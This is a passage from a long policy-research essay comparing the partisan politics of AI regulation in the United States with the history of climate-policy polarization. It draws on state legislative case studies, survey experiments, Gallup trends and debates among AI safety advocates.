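| Idaho, 2019 | Secret software in decisions about release before trial | Opened the tools' records to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI analysis of video job interviews | Required notice and the applicant's consent | Both parties in favor |
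| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Required some employers to report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance pricing | Made insurers test their systems and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks of facial recognition | Paused new purchases by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

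Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how a bill defines the problem, which policy tool it uses, which policy area it belongs to, and who takes part in the debate.

How lawmakers define a problem can affect whether it becomes partisan. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, and a lawyer for criminal defense attorneys called it theoretical. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked. Illinois lawmakers moved in the opposite direction, from openness in a 2019 law to racial bias in a 2021 law, and some Republicans who could accept the first law opposed the second. The Trump administration has raised a similar objection in attacking Colorado's later law against algorithmic discrimination.

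Rules that only require companies to inform people attract both parties more easily than rules that give government a larger role. This agreement can be shallow. Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a first step toward stricter rules, while Republicans may accept it to prevent them. Jacobson and colleagues call this a pseudo-consensus. Early bipartisan votes may therefore overstate how much the parties agree.

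Different groups took part in the debate over each bill. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the company Clearview AI. Republican legislators in the survey gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, but businesses don't always oppose regulation. In Idaho, the trade group for bail insurers helped write the bill because the software threatened its members' business.

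Sponsors can sometimes choose which existing policy debate a bill joins. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so it did not become purely a fight over law enforcement. In the survey, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% and 31% for self-driving vehicles.

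The cases cannot show which trigger matters most, because several usually appeared together. Colorado's insurance bill, for example, involved an argument about discrimination, organized business opposition and an industry the parties had fought over before. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it misses any that partisan conflict killed. The developers who were absent or poorly organized in these debates have since become much more effective lobbyists.

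### Experiments on politicizing AI

The cleanest test of how a party cue affects opinion on AI would describe the same rule to everyone, but tell some people that Trump supports it, others that Democratic leaders do, and others nothing about who supports it. Experiments on AI politics so far have varied other things.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. Everyone could then offer to sign a petition on Change.org.

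In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. But the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 points, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on signing. Politicizing AI therefore reduced mobilization in this experiment, except when the politician warned about harm, as a supporter of AI safety laws would.

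Pessimists responded more to the optimistic message and optimists to the pessimistic one, so opinion became less polarized. The opposite usually happens when a party's voters resist messages from the other side. The results probably differed here because the politician had no party, so readers could resist only the argument. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Real party cues come from familiar people and can continue for years.

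Beliefs about who gains and loses from AI may contribute to a partisan fight. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, a significant portion of whom expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers. These people preferred policies that delay job losses. Dolan (2026) explained in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that more optimistic respondents preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining. The beliefs already followed party lines to some extent, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

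A single survey cannot show that politicians would succeed, or whether people's beliefs shaped their politics or the other way round. This one also concerns jobs, whereas AI safety laws deal mostly with dangerous systems. But other evidence suggests that fears about work are becoming partisan. *The Politics of AI* found that by early 2026 Democrats were about 4 points more likely than Republicans to see a risk of losing their job to AI. Differences in education explained why Democrats also used AI more often (30% against 25% reported frequent use), but not why they were more likely to see this risk.

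Studies that mention parties or presidents have linked them to something other than an AI rule, or have not used random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, and measured support for regulation and for a halt to AI development. Because the study linked parties to abuses of AI, it tested whether voters excuse their own side.

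*What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports a July 2024 poll in which 48% of Biden's voters and 48% of Trump's voters favored protecting Americans from AI harms over beating China. The two groups hardly differed on strict rules in general, but they were about 20 points apart on repealing Biden's AI order. Biden's name may have created much of that gap. But repealing an order is also a different question from regulating AI, and Trump's voters may have disliked something in the order.

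### Mixed signals from Republican leaders

Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and has tried to block state AI laws. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A Republican who listened only to them would get a clear message against regulation. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that Trump's order against state laws had already clarified where each side stands.

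But other prominent Republicans disagree with Trump. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, wants AI regulated. Senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and 17 Republican governors opposed it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, campaigns against preemption and reports that most Americans want strong rules. According to *Poll*, even Dean Ball, who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly don't believe no regulation would be best.

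When a party's leaders disagree, its poll numbers move less because the leaders' effects on voters partly cancel out. Suppose 70 of 100 Republicans favor an AI law, and 30 (21 who favor it and 9 who don't) will adopt whatever position they hear from their leaders. If every leader attacks the law, support falls from 70 to 49. If half of the 30 hear from Trump's side and half from Bannon's, 15 of them end up in favor, and support falls only to 64. In a poll of 1,000 adults, a 6-point fall in one party would be hard to tell from noise.

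Division within a party also makes it harder for its voters to dismiss an argument because of who makes it. In Zaller's model, attentive Republicans resist a message that they recognize as Democratic. They can't easily dismiss a demand for AI rules as Democratic if they also hear it from Bannon, who is popular with some of Trump's most loyal supporters.

Trump's position is less clear than his attacks suggest. His accord with the AI companies could lead loyal supporters to conclude that the risks are real enough to need some oversight, but it gives them little reason to want a binding law.

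Republican voters' answers on preemption are consistent with a weak signal. In another survey by the Institute for Family Studies, reported in *Poll*, 43% of Trump voters opposed putting preemption in the annual defense bill, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. Among Harris voters, 70% opposed it and 14% supported it. Most Trump voters had not adopted his position, but a clearer signal could most easily move those who were unsure.

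Trump may find it easier to influence views of AI itself, since few Republicans campaign against it. In the spring of 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, Axios reported.

The division among Republicans may not last. Republican senators could vote against the moratorium in 2025 without appearing to side with Democrats, because it was a Republican proposal. If the new Democratic Congress passes AI bills, Republicans who want AI rules will have to support a Democratic bill against their own president. If most of them decline, Republican voters will hear a much more united message than they have so far.

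## When the parties split over climate policy, and what came first

Climate policy divided members of Congress by party before it divided voters. Democratic and Republican voters were already far apart by June 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions, the first such bill to pass either chamber. Since no such law existed, the split among voters was not a backlash against one, but some of it may have been a reaction to attempts to pass one, or to the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of rich countries.

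The table compares policy, votes in Congress and public opinion. The last three columns show how many supporters of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, and the gap between them.

| Year | Policy | Congress | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Governments agree on the Kyoto Protocol in December | In July, the Senate votes 95–0 to oppose a treaty that exempts developing countries | 48% | 52% | 4 |
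| 2001 | President George W. Bush rejects Kyoto | The Senate never votes on ratifying it | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2003 | Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman propose a cap on emissions | The Senate rejects it 43–55, with six Republicans in favor | 42% | 60% | 18 |
| 2008 | Senators propose another cap | Supporters get 48 of the 60 votes they need to proceed | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2009 | The Waxman–Markey bill would cap emissions and let companies trade permits | The House passes it 219–212, with eight Republicans in favor | 32% | 68% | 36 |
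| 2010 | Senate Democrats give up on a climate bill | The Senate holds no vote | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | The United States joins the Paris Agreement | President Barack Obama joins without asking the Senate | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | President Trump has reversed many climate policies | In 2025, Republicans cut clean energy tax credits without a single Democratic vote | 28% | 82% | 54 |

*The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives the party figures up to 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives those for 2026. Gallup has asked the question in March since 2001, so the 2009 figures predate the House vote by about three months.

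The 2026 figures exclude leaners, while the earlier ones apparently include them. This difference has little effect on the trend. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, kept independents separate and found a gap of 35 points in 2008, compared with 34 in the table. For 1997, the same method gives −1 rather than 4, probably because independents were then more likely than Democrats to think warming had begun. Without leaners, the gap went from −1 in 1997 to 35 in 2008 and 54 in 2026.

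The partisan gap on climate policy is now as wide as the gap on whether warming has begun. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, a gap of 56 points. That gap has never been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

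### Congress and the public before Kyoto

Global warming became a national issue in the summer of 1988, when a severe drought coincided with congressional hearings on it. By 1989, members of President George H. W. Bush's administration were opposing a climate treaty, but Republican voters were about as worried about warming as Democratic ones. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 on how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans showed almost no difference on any of the six.

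Guber added up each person's answers to get a score from 0 to 18 and adjusted for age, education, income, race and gender. A liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican in 1990, about 2 points higher in 2000 and about 4.5 points higher in 2010. So the divide over climate was the widest part of a broader divide over the environment.

In Congress, the parties had differed on the environment for much longer. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores each member from 0 to 100 on how often they vote the way it wants. Dunlap describes a modest but significant party difference in these scores since 1970, a noticeable gap after Republicans won the House in 1994, and a chasm by 2008. From the early 1970s until the mid-1990s, Democrats among the public were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to support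 more environmental spending. That gap began to widen in the late 1990s, a few years after the one in Congress.

The League's scores are an imperfect measure of the gap between the parties. The League chooses which votes to count, so the gap can grow partly because it picks more contentious ones, and the scores cover the environment in general rather than climate alone. But other research supports the same timing. Guber cites studies from the 1970s that found congressional votes on the environment already split by party, while the public's views hardly did. The political scientist David Karol, in *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), also traces the divide over several decades and emphasizes the interest groups allied with each party.

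Organized opposition to climate policy also began before the public split. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, date it to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks responded to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Together with fossil fuel companies, they promoted a few scientists who disputed the evidence for climate change. Republican leaders in Congress joined in after the 1994 election.

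The Senate's 95–0 vote for the Byrd–Hagel resolution in July 1997 gives a misleading impression of unity. The resolution, named after a Democrat and a Republican, opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or would limit rich countries' emissions without also committing developing countries to limits. Senators could vote for it whether they wanted a stronger treaty that covered China or no treaty at all.

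### The Kyoto campaign

President Bill Clinton began a campaign to win support for the Kyoto treaty with a televised White House conference on October 6, 1997. In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) tested the campaign's effect with two national telephone surveys with identical questions. They interviewed 688 adults in the weeks before the conference and 725 between December 20 and mid-February, after the debate had ended.

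The campaign increased news coverage of global warming. Between the summer and the autumn, newspaper stories on the subject rose from 214 to 519 and television stories from 12 to 224. But national opinion hardly changed. The share of people who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who expected warming in the future went from 74% to 75%.

Among strong supporters of the two parties, the gap grew on all four questions for which Krosnick and colleagues give party figures.

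| Belief or policy | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| Warming will happen in the future | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit businesses' air pollution | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

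A stable national average can hide movement like this because it combines groups that move by different amounts or in opposite directions:

Change in the national average = sum of (each group's share of the population × the change within that group)

Suppose strong Democrats and strong Republicans each make up 15% of adults. The share of strong Democrats who believed warming would happen in the future rose by 2 points, which adds 0.3 points to the national figure. The share of strong Republicans who believed it fell by 11 points, which subtracts 1.65. If the share among everyone else rose by about 3 points, the national figure would rise by 1 point, as it did. A pollster who published only that figure would report almost no change. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, warned that looking only at the whole population would lead to exactly the wrong conclusion.

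The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If strong supporters of each party made up 15% of each sample, there were only about 105 per party in each, and the margin of error on a change in the gap between them would be about ±17 points. The growth on any one question could then be chance. Growth on all four questions is more convincing, but the same people answered all four, and Krosnick and colleagues present the questions as examples from a longer questionnaire.

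The campaign also raised the share of people who called global warming extremely important to them personally, from 9% to 11%. Before the campaign, people in this group were much more likely than others to want government action, so the Clinton administration may have gained committed supporters even as it lost strong Republicans.

### From Kyoto to Waxman–Markey

Over the next decade, the gap grew among ordinary party supporters as well as strong ones. McCright and Dunlap combined ten annual Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, each with 1,000 to 1,060 adults. They examined four questions: whether warming had begun, whether humans were the main cause, whether people worried about it a great deal, and whether it would threaten their way of life. They then tested whether party predicted the answers more strongly over time, after adjusting for education, income, race, age, gender, religious attendance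 and sympathy for the environmental movement.

The party gap grew on all four questions. On whether warming had begun, it grew from 11 points in 2001 to 41 in 2010. The odds that a Democrat would say it had were 1.6 times a Republican's in 2001 and 5.6 times in 2010, an increase by a factor of about 3.6. The model that adjusts for age, education and income implies a factor of about 3.8, so changes in those traits among each party's supporters don't explain the split.

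Education and knowledge widened the gap. Among Democrats, 79% of college graduates and 59% of those without a degree thought warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Republicans who said they understood the issue very well were less likely to think so than other Republicans (37% against 44%). This fits the theory that attentive people learn their party's position first. Guber notes that Krosnick and colleagues found the reverse in 1997, when people who knew little about global warming were the most likely to follow their party.

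Each of the ten polls sampled different people, so McCright and Dunlap could not tell whether people had changed their minds or switched to the party that matched their views. They also did not measure what leaders said each year, so they had to infer leaders' influence from earlier research and the order of events.

In Gallup polls, the share of Democrats who thought global warming had begun rose by 24 points between 1997 and 2008, while the share of Republicans who thought so fell by 6. Four-fifths of the growth in the gap therefore came from Democrats becoming more convinced.

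Republican opinion shifted more after that. Between March 2008 and March 2010, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% to 29%, with 10 of those 13 points lost in the first year. Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, the Democratic congressmen behind the 2009 bill, published their draft at the end of March 2009, after Gallup's poll that month, so Republicans could not have been reacting to its contents. They may have been reacting to Obama's election and his promise to cut emissions. But Democratic belief fell by 8 points in that first year too, so the cause was probably something that affected both parties, such as the recession. Guber found that concern about air and water pollution followed much the same path as concern about global warming.

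### After 2010

Opposing climate policy became nearly a requirement for Republican politicians. In the spring and summer of 2009, Americans for Prosperity and other groups behind the conservative Tea Party movement directed public anger at the climate bill, according to Dunlap and colleagues. By the 2010 election, McCright and Dunlap write, skepticism about climate change was a litmus test for the party's candidates. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which funded clean energy, without any Republican votes in either chamber.

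Public opinion followed less steadily. After the climate bill failed, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun recovered to 40% in 2012, while the Democratic share fell slightly. The gap shrank from 41 points to 25, then returned to 41 by 2015. Before it widened again, an analyst could have concluded that the parties were coming back together.

Gallup now finds even wider gaps. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans attributed rising temperatures mainly to human activity, compared with 72% and 52% in 2001. The share of Republicans who worried a great deal about global warming fell to 6%, a record low. Here too, Democrats have moved more over the longer run. The average share of Democrats who worried a great deal rose from 49% between 2009 and 2016 to 69% since 2017, while the Republican average fell from 15% to 11%.

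### Did leaders' messages cause the split?

The order of events suggests that voters learned from politicians, but it cannot prove this. Politicians also respond to voters and activists, and politicians and the public can respond to the same events. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyzed speeches on climate change in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that lawmakers' attention followed news stories and outside events. A flood or a scientific report might prompt a speech and change public opinion at the same time.

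Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, tried to separate these influences for 2001 to 2013 using path analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. They concluded that political leaders affect public concern partly by generating news coverage. But the study explains the level of concern in the country as a whole, which, as the Kyoto surveys show, can reveal little about the gap between the parties. The estimates also depend on the researchers having correctly identified which factors affect which.

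Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, asked whether Democrats had made Republicans more skeptical of climate change. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism for every year from 1986 to 2014 and every quarter from 2001. They used software to measure how often party leaders and other possible influences appeared in news coverage. Skepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

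Their explanation would resolve a problem with the idea that Republican voters simply followed Republican leaders. Those voters should have heard mixed messages for much of this period, because McCain proposed a cap on emissions in 2003 and was the party's presidential nominee in 2008. An essay published by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, argues that even conservative news outlets had a mixed record on climate. According to the essay, Republicans overwhelmingly heard Democrats and liberals warning about climate change and demanding action.

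Democratic messages may not have been the main cause. Democrats spoke most about climate change when a treaty or bill was moving forward, which is also when industry lobbied hardest and conservative commentators were most active, so in a statistical model the effect of their opponents' campaigns can easily look like the effect of Democratic messages. A Republican might also have heard about Al Gore, the Democratic vice president who became the best-known climate campaigner, mainly from Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host who attacked the evidence for global warming. The experiment avoids the timing problem, but Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, and seeing one cue in a survey is very different from seeing years of news.

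Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006, so polls from before and after can help test Guber's suggestion that Gore may have emboldened opponents and helped to politicize the issue. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun barely changed, from 45% two months before the film to 46% ten months after it. But the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 52% in 2006 to 56% in 2007 and 59% in 2008. If the film caused a backlash, it first affected what Republicans thought of the coverage rather than whether they believed in warming.

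### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal gave researchers a rare chance to watch from the start as a climate proposal became partisan. Markey, by then a senator, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the plan for clean energy and jobs as a resolution in February 2019. For *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) surveyed voters in December 2018, when few had heard of the plan, and again in April 2019.

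In December 2018, 82% of respondents had never heard of the Green New Deal, but 64% of Republican voters supported its policies when the survey described them, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*. By April 2019, support among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week had fallen from 54% to 22%. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* reports that support fell much less among other Republicans. Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) found in *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* that Republicans had also become much more familiar with the plan.

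A 32-point fall in four months is far too large and fast for sorting to explain. Fox News's contribution is harder to determine, because people choose what to watch and its regular viewers were less supportive to begin with. They may have been more conservative and quicker to reject the plan once they learned from any source that prominent Democrats were behind it.

The Green New Deal also shows that a proposal can lose one party's voters without becoming law. The Senate voted it down 57–0 in March 2019, with most Democrats voting "present" rather than taking a side. But climate change was already one of the most partisan issues in the country, so Republicans already had a reason to distrust the plan. A proposal on a less partisan subject might have kept their support longer.

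### Did the split follow legislative pushes?

The partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew mostly when attempts to pass climate laws were weaker, which suggests that those attempts did not cause the split. The gap grew by 8 points between 1997 and 2001, the period that includes most of the fight over Kyoto. It then grew by 22 points between 2001 and 2008, under a president who opposed limits on emissions. From March 2008 to March 2010, which covers the most serious attempt to pass a climate law, it grew by only 7 points.

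There is some evidence that legislative pushes had a smaller effect. The gap among strong partisans grew during Clinton's Kyoto campaign, and the Gallup gap shrank for two years after the Waxman–Markey bill died. The Senate also considered caps on emissions several times during the Bush years. Such pushes may have helped voters learn where the parties stood, but they do not account for most of the gap's growth.

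The division in Congress fits the timing better because it widened sharply after 1994, a few years before the public began to split. Part of that division reflects broader political polarization, which Antonio and Brulle's *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (2011) describes as entwined with the fight over global warming. But broader polarization can't be the whole explanation, because Guber found that by 2010 global warming divided the parties more than any of nearly a dozen other national issues, including health care and illegal immigration.

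Organized opposition also came early, but in 1997, about five years into its campaign, the parties' supporters still hardly differed. This suggests that think tanks and companies influenced Republican voters mainly through politicians and commentators rather than directly. Most plausibly, opponents organized in the early 1990s, Republicans in Congress took up their arguments after 1994, and the Kyoto debate began to show voters which side each party was on. No single study has tested this whole sequence, and Democrats' growing belief in warming needs a further explanation, such as Gore's campaigning and the strengthening scientific evidence.

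### How much warning polls would have given

An analyst following Gallup's question could have been fairly sure by 2005 that the partisan gap was growing, about four years before the House voted on Waxman–Markey. The gap was 14 points wider in 2003 than in 1997, the first change to exceed the margin of error of about ±11 points. The increase since 1997 fell to 11 points in 2004, then rose to 19 in 2005. An analyst whose data began in 2001 would have had to wait until 2006.

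The question about news coverage would have given an earlier warning. In 1997, 27% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought the news generally exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, a gap of 10 points. The gap grew to 28 points by 2002 and 38 by 2004, when the gap on whether warming had begun was only 15. Distrust of the people reporting a problem may grow before disbelief in the problem itself. But someone watching in 1997 wouldn't have known which of Gallup's questions would show a widening gap first.

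Dunlap and colleagues give party differences on six questions about global warming, and averaging them avoids having to choose one question. Ignoring which party's figure was higher, the average difference was 16 points in 2001, 30 in 2008 and 38 in 2016. About two-thirds of the growth over those 15 years therefore came before Obama was elected.

The share of all Americans who thought global warming had begun rose from 48% in 1997 to 61% in 2008. A campaigner who looked only at this national figure would have mistakenly concluded that consensus was growing and that it was a good time to pass a law.

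Some people correctly anticipated Republican resistance. Before the 2008 election, Dunlap and McCright thought a McCain victory might offer the best chance of winning over skeptics, according to Science News' *(Political) party animals*. The article warned that Republicans might harden their position if Obama won and pushed costly climate policies. Obama won, and 168 of the 176 Republicans who voted on the Waxman–Markey climate bill opposed it.

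The polls would have been less useful for predicting whether the bill would become law. Democrats controlled both chambers, and 44 House Democrats voted against the bill. Dunlap and colleagues list reasons besides polarization for its failure, including the recession, an Obama administration that did not at first make it a priority, and environmental groups that courted corporate leaders instead of building public support.

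## Whether AI will follow climate policy

AI policy resembles climate policy most in how Trump talks about it and least in how AI companies and Republican voters have reacted. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a Democratic hoax and compared it to the "Global Warming Scam", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Within days, Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, blamed an orchestrated media campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026). These statements were the clearest signal yet to Republican voters that concern about AI is Democratic.

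People who write about AI safety disagree about whether AI will follow climate policy. Some think advocates can prevent a party split if they choose their allies and causes carefully. Others expect party conflict once enough voters care about AI, whatever advocates do. Still others think climate policy is a poor guide to AI, or that polarization damaged climate policy less than people suppose.

### The case for avoiding party ties

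Jeffrey Heninger argues in a report for the research group AI Impacts, summarized in *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, that environmentalism became partisan because of decisions by particular people. In his account, climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. This let fossil fuel companies win over Republican politicians, and a series of badly designed climate proposals during the 1990s helped them.

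AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* points out that the partisan divide over the environment is wider than it is in other countries, on other American issues or in earlier decades. This is the main evidence that the split was avoidable. If concern for the environment were inherently left-wing, the parties should have been just as far apart in 1990.

Advocates who apply this history to AI warn that a universal goal like human survival offers little protection against polarization, since everyone wanted a livable planet too. People disagree about the remedies, and companies that would lose money have a reason to persuade one party to reject them. Many AI safety proposals restrict large companies or rely on treaties, so they already sound Democratic to many Republicans. Advocates should therefore find sponsors in both parties before endorsing a bill, and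 keep quiet about unrelated causes. A Republican who dislikes an AI safety group's views on immigration may stop trusting what it says about AI.

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* argues that Heninger shows polarization happened but not that environmentalists' choices caused it. Heninger rejects several other explanations and keeps the one that remains, without establishing what would have happened if environmentalists had acted differently. The review proposes instead that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and that each side was powerful enough to win over a party. The fight began in the 1990s, when policies first threatened the companies' profits. In that case, more outreach to Republicans might only have delayed the fight.

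Seeking sponsors in both parties can also mean giving up provisions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is strengthening the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it with her. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require audits when AI systems help to build new models. Trahan may have to drop these provisions to keep a Republican co-author.

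### The case for acting before voters notice

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that AI policy becomes volatile once voters care about it. Politicians connect AI to the issues they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, calls for a pause in AI development, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has long attacked big technology companies, now attacks AI companies too. Voters may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. Whether a law passes then depends more on the economy and the national mood than on the law's merits.

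Leicht would therefore handle issues differently depending on how much precision they need. Job losses will attract attention anyway, so advocates should prepare policies that politicians will want to adopt when that happens. Rules for the most advanced models are easy to get wrong, so industry and advocates should settle them quietly, while compromise is still possible. Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, but says voters can still judge their representatives on the result.

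An issue can be volatile without dividing the parties. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, connects the two by predicting that AI will sort into existing party politics as trade and immigration did. The trade example weakens the case for expecting AI to follow climate policy, because Trump turned many Republicans against free trade. AI may fit into existing party politics without Democrats becoming the party of regulation.

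In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht also warns against recruiting a mass following. A movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and those causes could take it over. It would struggle to change its demands as the technology changed. Leicht thinks the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety groups had organized that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured.

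Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the opposite advice. AI safety advocates spent years talking mainly to experts and officials, and lobbyists and populists filled the space they left. Organizers interviewed for the article want to recruit people who worry about their jobs, their children or a nearby data center, because industry can outspend AI safety groups but may not be able to outvote a broad coalition. Such a coalition could win more votes for a law, but it could also tie the law to causes that one party dislikes.

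It may be too late to pass AI laws without much public attention. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, most voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote in November. But a Republican donor quoted by The Daily Beast thought voters weren't focused on AI beyond data centers. If that is right, Congress could still quietly pass technical rules on audits or incident reports.

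### The case against the climate comparison

Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach* suggests that American arguments about AI are better understood as populism against institutionalism. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, both think it is too dangerous to continue developing AI without a plan. If this becomes the main divide, each party will be split, and the partisan gap in polls will not reflect most of the conflict.

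By contrast, a left-wing writer argues in *The current AI strategic landscape* that AI has the same opposing sides as climate, with the public and experts against corporations and government. The writer thinks a left–right split is almost inevitable and finds this alarming because campaigns of this kind win slowly and AI may not leave enough time.

Another objection is that polarization did limited harm to climate policy. Solar and wind power became cheap enough to spread even in states whose leaders opposed climate laws. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* adds that without Al Gore, neither party might have supported serious action, so having one committed party may be better than having none. Democrats eventually passed a major climate law alone, though Republicans cut its tax credits three years later.

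How much this should reassure AI safety advocates depends on how expensive safety is. If researchers find cheap methods that also improve AI products, companies will adopt them without a law, much as power companies bought cheap solar panels. If safety requires companies to delay profitable models, it will depend much more on rules, and a party determined to block those rules could do far more damage.

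### Seven points of comparison

**Early industry opposition.** Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks organized against climate policy several years before voters split over it. Opponents of AI regulation have also started early. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026 and claimed $140 million, according to Transformer. This makes a partisan split like the one over climate more likely, especially if the money pays for messages to Republicans. If it supports sympathetic candidates in both parties, it could block laws without dividing voters.

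**Divisions within industry.** AI companies are much more divided than fossil fuel companies were, which makes AI less likely to follow the path of climate policy. In July, thousands of AI company employees signed a letter urging the US government to get involved in regulation (Financial Express, *Fear plays into China's hands*, 2026). In September, the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had convinced him of the need to slow down (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026).

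But many of Trump's allies in venture capital think the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. OpenAI's leaders are on both sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call, while its president backs Leading the Future (GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*).

**Visible harms.** Some harms from AI are easier to see than a gradual rise in temperature. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution cites a database with more than 260 incidents in 2026 in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The Pulse of NH reported that in October, 73% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Visible harms help people agree that a problem exists, but not necessarily on what to do about it. Covid was highly visible, and the parties still split over it within months. Leicht expects the gravest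 AI risks to give little clear warning, while local disruption gets most of the attention.

Rivalry with China widens the partisan divide over slowing AI down, but it also leads both parties to support export controls. Trump's argument that rules would help China resembles the Senate's 1997 objection to a climate treaty that exempted developing countries. It also appeals to Republican voters, who care more than Democrats about winning the AI race. But in November 2026, when lawmakers proposed tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, Lau and colleagues reported that the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. No equally prominent climate measure let Republicans support regulation while being tough on a rival.

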